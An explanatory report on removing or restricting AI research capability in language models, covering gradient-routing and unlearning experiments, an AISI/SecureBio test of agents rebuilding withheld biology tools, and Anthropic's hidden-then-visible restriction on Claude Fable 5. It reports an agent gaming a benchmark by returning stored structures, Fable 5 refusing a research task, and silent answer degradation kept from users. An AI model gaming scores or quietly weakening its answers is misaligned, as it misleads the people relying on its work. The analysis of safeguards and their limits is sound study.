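Anthropic tests how much each model it releases can speed up training code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups equal about 1.6 doublings for Opus 4, 2 for the human and 5.7 for Mythos Preview.

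The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting anything like a 52-fold gain in real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4 by rewriting a program, timing it and trying again, which is ordinary performance engineering.

Anthropic has also given agents a problem with more room for ideas, which was to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. The result can be expressed as the share of a gap that a method closes:

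share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Results are measured by how much of the gap they recover between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

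Automated search can make up for missing knowledge by running more trials, which makes it harder to weaken a model's AI research ability by removing its knowledge of machine learning. Suppose a well-informed agent needs 100 five-minute training runs to find an improvement, and an uninformed one needs 1,000. On one GPU, the first agent takes a little over eight hours and the second takes about three and a half days. With ten GPUs, the second agent also finishes in a little over eight hours.

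An agent that lacks knowledge of large-scale training could not make up for it so easily with more trials, because no company could afford 1,000 week-long runs on thousands of chips. The agent could test ideas on small models instead, but the supervision experiment suggests that methods that work on small models may not work at full size.

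## Experiments on removing capabilities from model weights

Researchers have removed biology, a programming language, arithmetic and coding as a whole from models' weights. None of these experiments removed AI research skill and then measured coding, so they bear on the overlap between the two only by analogy. The analogy is closer when the removed subject had more in common with what the model was supposed to keep.

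### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a form of gradient routing that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons, which are simple units that each combine many numbers into one. GRAM keeps this block as a general "core" and adds smaller blocks, called modules, beside it. There is one module for each restricted subject, typically a tenth as wide as the core. With four subjects, the combined output is

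output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + … + m₄ × module₄(input)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training and removal then work as follows:

1. The developer labels the training data as general or as belonging to one of the restricted subjects.
2. On general text, the core learns as usual. In some batches the software also turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
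3. On virology papers, the software turns on the core and the virology module. The model uses both to make its predictions, but the software freezes the general weights, so only the module learns.
4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, or leaves it on for trusted users. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model from one training run.

Step 3 follows the simplified description in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. In the realistic experiments, Roland and colleagues froze the general weights in only about half of the restricted batches, because freezing them every time makes the rest of the model worse.

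The experiments measured performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology papers only as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a small trial on children's stories, always freezing the general weights gave a ratio of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the deleted topics, compared with 0.97 and 0.89 when they were never frozen. What the general weights learned from stories on the deleted topics helped with all the other stories and stayed in the model after the deletion.

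### What GRAM removed

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's internal codebase.

Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and it barely reduced the model's performance on other subjects. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five.

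Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using the version that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to data filtering at every size, and it fell further behind an ordinary model on the deleted subjects as model size increased. They suggest that a small model improves on specialised text mainly by learning general language, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it has more to lose. The trend is encouraging for removal, though they trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters.

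GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When half of the training data had no label, filtering had to treat that half as general text, and its ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Once a GRAM module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology papers also mostly change that module, an effect called absorption. The ratios on general data were 0.99 for filtering and 0.96 for GRAM. These figures give a selectivity of 0.15 / 0.01 = 15 for filtering and 0.40 / 0.04 = 10 for GRAM, although GRAM removed far more. Rounding alone could put filtering's selectivity anywhere from 10 to 30.

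All these results measure how well a model predicts text, and none of the models were tested on actual tasks. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether later training, such as reinforcement learning, would weaken the separation, and coding agents get much of their skill from that training. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. According to both accounts, some abilities may overlap so much with wanted ones that no method can separate them cleanly.

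### Why Lisp is an easier case than machine learning code

A function that squares a number is `(defun square (x) (* x x))` in Lisp and `def square(x): return x * x` in Python, which differ only in notation. A model without its Lisp module loses the Lisp notation but retains the concept of a function and the ability to call one and find mistakes in it, which it learned from 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages. Lisp made up only about one in 60 of the code tokens. It is also easy to label, since a file's language is usually obvious from its name, and few customers would miss it.

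Most machine learning code is written in Python, which a coding assistant also needs, so the model has to keep its knowledge of Python syntax. In PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, adjusting the weights takes two commands, `loss.backward()` to calculate the gradient and `optimizer.step()` to apply it. Nearly everything around them is ordinary programming, such as reading files, recording results and recovering from crashes. Removing knowledge of the two commands would achieve little, because they are easy to find in the manual, while removing knowledge of ordinary programming would ruin the model as a coding assistant.

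A good researcher's program may also look much like a beginner's. One might set the learning rate to 0.0003 and the other to 0.003, with nothing in the file to explain why one choice is better. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, the extra error fell mostly on a small number of subject-specific words. Such words carry much of the knowledge that a developer would want to remove in virology, but in a training program they would mostly be the names of library functions.

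Lisp is a better stand-in for a laboratory's private training system, which has its own commands that no customer uses. GRAM's success with Lisp therefore gives some support for removing know-how about large-scale training, but very little for removing machine learning in general.

### Biology and its neighbours

Knowledge of biology from an encyclopedia is harder to remove than knowledge of Lisp because biology overlaps with medicine, chemistry and ecology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer of the network, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons, without adding any modules, and let biology articles change only that part. For a tenth of the other articles, they turned the reserved part off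 so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of general knowledge, the model with the deleted part knew less biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. So it had learned some chemistry and medicine from articles that the strict filter discarded, but less of the biology in them than the weakly filtered model had.

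The method slightly slowed the learning of general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues equate the slowdown to losing 5% of the training compute in one part of their paper and 6% in another. A developer might accept this slowdown if the alternative were training a second model.

The subjects closest to AI research would be data science, performance engineering and the machine learning that customers do themselves. A method that preserves some ability in these subjects is therefore more useful than a strict filter. However, the experiment tested whether the model could predict encyclopedia articles, which consist mostly of facts, and the model was thousands of times smaller than a commercial one.

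### Making a model less entangled

These results fit the common view that removal does more damage when wanted and unwanted knowledge are entangled inside the network. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already found that every unlearning method tested did worse when the forget and retain sets were more entangled. That comparison used different sets of data, so other differences between them could have affected the results.

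Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using the routing method of Shilov and colleagues for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. The longer they used it, the more the models' internal activity on biology articles differed from their activity on other articles. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model, without deleting the reserved part, and compared the damage to other subjects at the same amount of forgetting.

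With two of the methods, unlearning did about four times less damage to the most disentangled models than to the most entangled one. With the third, it did 1.3 times less, and the margins of error overlapped. If a fourfold reduction also held for scores on real tasks, it would raise a selectivity of 2 to 8. Wybitul and colleagues caution that routing may have changed more than the models' entanglement, but they could rule out the data and the unlearning method as explanations.

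The neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, which were not in the retain set, again took more damage than distant subjects such as history. Disentangling reduced this damage under two of the methods, but the results under the third were unclear.

Entanglement therefore depends partly on how a developer trains a model, and a developer can reduce it. How much it could be reduced between AI research and coding is unknown. Biology and history have little in common to begin with, whereas a training script and a billing script share a language, tools and most of their logic. Before paying for a new training run, a developer could at least measure the entanglement by comparing an existing model's internal activity on research code with its activity on customers' code.

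### Setting the weights behind coding to zero

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, removed coding ability from three finished models by setting a small set of weights to zero. They estimated how much each weight mattered for predicting code by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which roughly predicts how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They did the same for Wikipedia articles. They then zeroed the 0.5% of weights that mattered most for code, except those also in the top 0.5% for the Wikipedia articles.

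As a control, the researchers zeroed an equal number of other weights of similar size. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval, a Python coding test, and on a school mathematics test.

| Model | Test | Before | Coding weights removed | Control weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Python | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| | Mathematics | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
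| Mistral 7B | Python | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| | Mathematics | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Python | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| | Mathematics | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

The models could still write fluent text and did only slightly worse on a test of common sense, but their performance in mathematics fell more. With coding as the unwanted ability and mathematics as the wanted one, selectivity was about 1.3 for the larger Llama model, 2.5 for Mistral and 5.3 for the smaller Llama. Kum and colleagues therefore describe the weights as biased towards code but not exclusive to it.

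The experiment did not separate one kind of coding from another. HumanEval, the only coding test, includes neither large software projects nor AI research. If anything, the results suggest that different kinds of coding share weights. Kum and colleagues identified the coding weights from programs in ten languages and deliberately left out Python, yet the models' Python scores fell to zero. GRAM could remove Lisp and keep other languages because it removed what was particular to Lisp, whereas this experiment removed something the languages had in common.

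The same technique could test the overlap with AI research more directly. A developer could find the weights that matter most for research code, exclude those that also matter for customers' code, and set the rest to zero. If almost no weights remained after the exclusion, or if zeroing them did not reduce research skill, this would be evidence that the two skills share weights. Kum and colleagues did not try this. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) removed single abilities, such as translation, from a small model, but none of its 24 tests covered coding.

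### How quickly removed abilities return

Removing a capability during training generally has a longer-lasting effect than removing it afterwards. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology until the models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 13 million tokens of biology after a standard unlearning method, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or deletion of the reserved part. The 92 million tokens are equivalent to about two thirds of the biology in the original training data, which came to about 137 million tokens.

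Roland and colleagues found the same pattern with much less further training, about half a million tokens per subject. That training reversed most of the effect of unlearning, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the difference. One experiment aimed to remove multiplication and division from models while keeping addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues trained a model that could do all four to give the same answers as one that had never learned to multiply. The two then behaved almost identically, but the first relearned multiplication much faster because its weights still held most of what it needed. When they trained a new model from random weights to imitate an unlearned one, it relearned much more slowly.

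The arithmetic experiment is also a rare case of removing one skill while keeping a closely related one. The best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. But each arithmetic problem contains a symbol that shows which skill it needs, while a request to fix a training script has no symbol marking it as AI research or commercial coding.

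*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that filtering was effective and selective in models that work with proteins, but that its effects did not necessarily last through further training.

### A forget set for AI research

Before running these experiments on AI research, a developer would have to decide which data counts as AI research. Shilov and colleagues sorted Wikipedia with an existing topic classifier, and Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets at once. Code would need finer labels because a project for training a language model also contains ordinary software, such as tests, installation scripts and programs that convert files.

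The library a program uses would not be enough to distinguish AI research from customers' work either, because a bank's fraud detector and a large language model may both use PyTorch. They differ in the design of the network, the data, and the code that coordinates the chips. Programs that use only pandas, a library for handling tables, or scikit-learn, a library for standard statistical models, would nearly always be customers' work.

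Routing allows a third label besides forget and retain. Shilov and colleagues left most of their articles unlabelled, and those articles trained the whole network. A narrow forget set for AI research might divide the material like this:

| Material | Label |
|---|---|
| Code and logs from training runs on thousands of chips | Forget |
| Papers on predicting the results of very large runs from small ones | Forget |
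| Kernels for training large language models | Forget |
| General guides to GPU programming | Unlabelled |
| PyTorch code for training a neural network of moderate size | Unlabelled |
| Guides to fine-tuning a downloaded model | Retain |
| Data analysis with pandas, and fraud or sales forecasts with scikit-learn | Retain |
| Statistics for comparing two versions of a web page | Retain |
| Web servers, databases, testing and ordinary debugging | Retain |

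This table divides machine learning into capabilities to remove and capabilities to keep for customers, and it keeps all of data science. The division depends more on the purpose and scale of the work than on the programming involved, and purpose is harder for a classifier to recognise than vocabulary. A broader forget set that included all PyTorch code would be easier to assemble, but it would do more damage to customers' work.

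A classifier would make most of its errors in separating documents about frontier model development from documents about customers' machine learning. Shilov and colleagues cite a biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 10,000 about frontier model development, and a classifier identifies them with the same accuracy. It would find 9,800 of them, miss 200, and wrongly flag about 12,500 others. Many of those 12,500 would probably be about customers' machine learning, since those documents look most like the ones about frontier development.

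Absorption could make this worse. It helps when the unlabelled material is virology that the classifier missed. But if the material is a retailer's PyTorch code, a module for frontier research might absorb part of that too, and deleting the module would make the model worse at the retailer's work. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their models, where subjects close to biology also drifted away from the rest. To protect customers' machine learning work, a developer would have to include plenty of it in the retain set.

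The developer would also need to leave out some of the exercises agents practise late in training, such as speeding up a training run or tuning a network. Agents would still practise finding bugs, measuring running times and trying again after a failure, because customers need these skills.

An informative experiment would be to train three versions of one model: one on all the data, one on everything except the narrow forget set, and one on everything except machine learning material. Researchers would then give all three the same practice on ordinary coding tasks and test them on research engineering and unfamiliar software projects, with web search available. They would repeat the tests after some further training. The third version's results would show how much commercial coding ability depends on machine learning material.

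### Rebuilding AI tools from a description

Removal also achieves little if a coding agent can reconstruct what is missing. Developers of AI tools for biology sometimes publish a paper but withhold the program, to protect their business or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether agents could rebuild such tools.

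Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures. The third, which they do not name, designs molecules, and its program has never been public. To rebuild a tool, each agent received the training data, a way to score its work, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It had 12 hours, one modest GPU and no internet access, and could design the tool however it liked. The researchers then scored one function of each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance.

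Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% on ProteinMPNN with only the abstract and 109.5% with the full paper, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% and 90.5%. All four agents matched the original molecule designer or came within about 2% of it, with or without the full paper, though that test left little room for improvement. An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. The agents concentrated on one measure and the original developers had not, so scores above 100% do not mean that the agents built better tools.

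No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures from a table instead of training a model to generate new ones. Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of their proteins contained a beta sheet, a common structural element present in 98 of RFdiffusion3's 100 proteins.

The agents may have remembered some of the answers. The code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of memorisation, which varied between agents. Even so, an abstract leaves out most of what a programmer needs to know, and the agents filled in the missing details well enough to match two of the tools. This strengthens the objection that a user could make up for missing machine learning literature with a short prompt.

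The agents in this test still had all their machine learning skills, so the test cannot show what a model without those skills would do. They also had the right training data, which an outsider might not be able to get. The tools were small enough to test on one GPU, unlike a system for training on thousands of chips.

Removing a capability from one product would also leave users free to choose another. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 87% on ProteinMPNN with the abstract and 92% with the paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task.

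## A restriction in practice: Claude Fable 5 and frontier model development

Since June 2026, Anthropic has screened requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, and withheld the model's full ability from frontier model development, the work of building the most capable models. The restriction does not remove anything from the model's weights, which are the same as those of Claude Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that only vetted partners can use. The restriction therefore tests whether a company can distinguish requests for frontier model development from requests for ordinary coding, even if both use the same skills.

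### The hidden version

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's output). When a classifier detected one of these subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safeguards, and has since rewritten the passage. According to the original passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or accelerator design. It would still answer these requests itself, and the user would see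 no notice.

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal activity to shift its answers in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended one, in a part of the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic did not quantify in the passage how much worse the answers would be.

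According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes for weakening one ability in a running model caused repeated reasoning failures, severe enough that the company investigated whether the model was in distress. The version Anthropic launched did not raise the company's measures of distress.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Those terms do little to stop people willing to break them, so the company wanted to enforce the rule in the product itself.

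The safety reason goes back to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company worried that it might be helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Those developers could train on Claude's output, or learn Anthropic's methods from leaks and from studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract more investment and chip production to the whole field. In June, Anthropic added the concern that customers could use Claude to write training software, pointing to the ability of recent models to speed up their own development.

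Anthropic concluded that the overall effect of faster AI progress on risk was not obvious. Faster progress leaves less time to study dangerous systems, improve safeguards and pass laws. But the February report also lists ways it might reduce risk, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments or producing advanced AI before computing hardware becomes even more plentiful.

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 as a model that could help human researchers, whether or not it could automate research. This is a much lower bar than the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated R&D as very low, though METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"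 section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that rating inadequately supported.

### Objections to the restriction

The secrecy of the restriction caused the most anger. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the post Willison was commenting on, describes the problem for a small business. Ready's travel app sorts search results with a model that Ready trained. If Fable 5 gave bad advice about that model, Ready could not tell whether Fable 5 had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or the hidden restriction was active.

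Ready's work was probably not a target of the restriction, but Ready could not confirm that. Users also cannot report mistakes they cannot see, so Anthropic would have lost information it needed to improve the classifier. The one practical advantage of secrecy is that people trying to evade a safeguard do not learn when it has caught them, but it disadvantaged every customer who trained models for legitimate reasons.

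Nathan Lambert, who had led work on open models at Ai2, objected to the restriction, which targeted work close to his own legitimate research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product, but asked why it had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. This difference made the safeguard look like a way to protect the company's market position.

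The commercial objection is hard to settle because a company would want the same restriction whether it feared that its rivals were reckless or that they would succeed. In its current developer documentation, Anthropic describes the restricted category as help with building competing models. This commercial description gives the critics some support, but the safety concern may still be sincere.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports two further criticisms. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would advance and power would become more concentrated. This objection applies even if the restriction is visible. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the limits to hold back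 AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's description of frontier development did not include such research, though its separate biology safeguards affected some of it.

The restriction has also made the hazard harder to study. It kept Fable 5 out of one trial of open-ended research and made its result in another hard to interpret, so outside researchers know less about the research ability of a model that Anthropic considered too risky to offer without limits.

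### The change to visible handling

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. On June 10, it told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that the classifier might flag more harmless requests by mistake. It published a revised system card on June 11. In Claude's apps, an Opus model now answers flagged requests, and the user sees which model replied. In the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and gives the reason, but customers can choose to have another model answer. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

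The revised passage omits the 0.03% estimate, which described the hidden version and is a poor guide to how often the visible one intervenes. Anthropic first promised customers that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. In the revision, it instead says this about the vast majority of "AI development or research".

US export controls later made Fable 5 unavailable until July 1, but Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the controls to a separate cybersecurity problem.

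In October, the support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* described the restriction's target as "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". Its examples were distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Kernels were new to the list, which no longer mentioned pretraining pipelines. The list is not exhaustive, so the restriction may still cover pretraining pipelines. The classifier also processes files, search results and the model's memory, so material the user did not type can trigger it.

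By late November, Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* also listed safety classifiers on several cheaper models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, so these models may not all restrict frontier development. The arrangement of one set of weights with two levels of safeguards has continued in Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

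### A small cost to coding customers

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of how much all the safeguards together reduce a model's usefulness to a programmer. The table shows the percentage scores that Anthropic published with the models. It also includes Opus 4.8, which answers when a safeguard intervenes.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
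| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The safeguards lowered Fable 5's scores on the two SWE-bench tests by half a point or less. The drop on Terminal-Bench was larger, and Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of attempts. Anthropic does not say why these switches happened, but cybersecurity is a likely reason, since the company warns users to expect frequent switches in that field even for routine work. The frontier development safeguard can account for only part of each drop.

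These tests don't measure how much the restriction affects customers who train models, because few of the tasks resemble their work. The best evidence about those customers is what the support page says about billing. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The categories it charges for are biology, distillation and frontier development, which it says had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

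Cybersecurity is not on that list, although attackers and ordinary programmers both look for bugs. This fits the evidence from task inventories that a few frontier tasks have a distinctive vocabulary. It also reflects where Anthropic drew the boundaries. It is easier for a classifier to detect only accelerator design and very large training systems than to separate all AI research from all other programming.

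The restriction can also block legitimate research even if its false-positive rate is low. Anthropic's support page advises professional biologists not to use Fable 5, because the safeguards block a large fraction of biology that could be either helpful or harmful. Yet biology is one of the categories with the fewest false positives. Blocking a drug designer doesn't count as an error, because the classifier is correctly applying a broad rule. Similarly, a university group building distributed training software could lose access to Fable 5 without adding to the false positives.

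### AI research that looks like ordinary programming

Much AI research seems to fall outside the restriction. The table compares some typical tasks with Anthropic's published descriptions. The answers are judgements, since the company has not published the classifier's exact rules.

| Task | Do the published descriptions cover it? |
|---|---|
| Designing software to train one model on thousands of chips | Yes |
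| Designing an AI chip | Yes |
| Writing a kernel for an unusual chip | Yes, for certain chips |
| Writing a kernel for a common Nvidia GPU | Apparently not |
| Preparing text for pretraining | Unclear, since only the June descriptions name pretraining pipelines |
| Speeding up a fine-tuning script | Apparently not |
| Testing a new optimiser on a small model | Apparently not |
| Improving a coding agent's scaffold | Apparently not |

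None of the seven RE-Bench tasks clearly matches Anthropic's examples. The tasks are small, and the kernel task uses an ordinary Nvidia GPU. In METR's pilot study, Fable 5 helped people a lot with speeding up a fine-tuning script, a task that closely resembles other performance work.

Fable 5 also came first on the original version of FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long engineering problems that included designing new optimisers. Its average rank was 2.12, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 3.26. These ranks are averaged over all the problems, so they don't show how Fable 5 did on machine learning alone. But a model barred from most AI research would probably not have done so well.

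Even within the restricted class, a customer loses only the difference in capability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Trials by Kirgis and colleagues showed that Opus 4.8 can do research engineering well, and an organisation building a frontier model can still use it, along with other companies' models. The restriction probably slows such an organisation somewhat, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate by how much from the published figures.

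### What a false-positive rate leaves out

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and Anthropic's September statement covers only one of them:

false-positive rate = harmless requests flagged / all harmless requests

miss rate = restricted requests not flagged / all restricted requests

The first can be tiny while the second is large. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of a million requests, and 270 of those are about frontier development. The table shows two invented cases that differ only in how many frontier development requests customers sent.

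| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about frontier development | 300 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 270 |
| Wrongly flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Missed | 30 | 730 |
| False-positive rate | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 73% |

The company would see the same 300 flagged requests in both cases. Checking them would show that nine in ten were correctly flagged, but not whether the classifier had caught most of the restricted requests or about a quarter of them. To find out, the company would have to examine requests that the classifier let through. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would find, on average, 0.03 missed requests in Case A and 0.73 in Case B, so the company could not reliably tell the two cases apart with a review of that size.

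For the same reason, the estimate that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic does not mean that 0.03% of traffic was frontier development. The share would also be small if the classifier recognised only the most obvious requests.

For cybersecurity, the miss rate is at least partly known. Poireault reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that led to the export controls. A comparable test for frontier development would use realistic requests from people known to be building large models, including the routine work that fills most of their day. The testers would first have to decide which routine work counts as frontier development. If debugging a data loader for a frontier model counts, the classifier probably misses a great deal. If only specialised work counts, the miss rate may be low, but the restriction then leaves most of the model's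 help available.

### Separating requests and separating skills

A developer can restrict requests for frontier development even if the model uses exactly the same abilities for that work as for a customer's website, as long as something in the text or files shows which kind of work it is. Removing a skill from the weights requires the abilities themselves to be at least partly separate, which the removal experiments tried to achieve with biology and Lisp.

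For example, Claude used the same debugging skill to repair Anthropic's crashing training jobs and its API, so the skill could not be removed for one task and kept for the other. A classifier might well tell the two tasks apart, because the files for the training repairs would describe a large training cluster.

Anthropic's revision made the restriction even less like removing a capability. The hidden version was meant to make Fable 5 worse at certain work, and early prototypes also damaged its reasoning. The visible version leaves Fable 5 unchanged and sends that work to another model. This requires no forget set or new training run, which helps explain how Anthropic could replace the hidden version within days.

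The classifier works as a safeguard only as long as people have to use the model through Anthropic's servers. Someone who stole the weights could use all of the model's skill at frontier development without the classifier.
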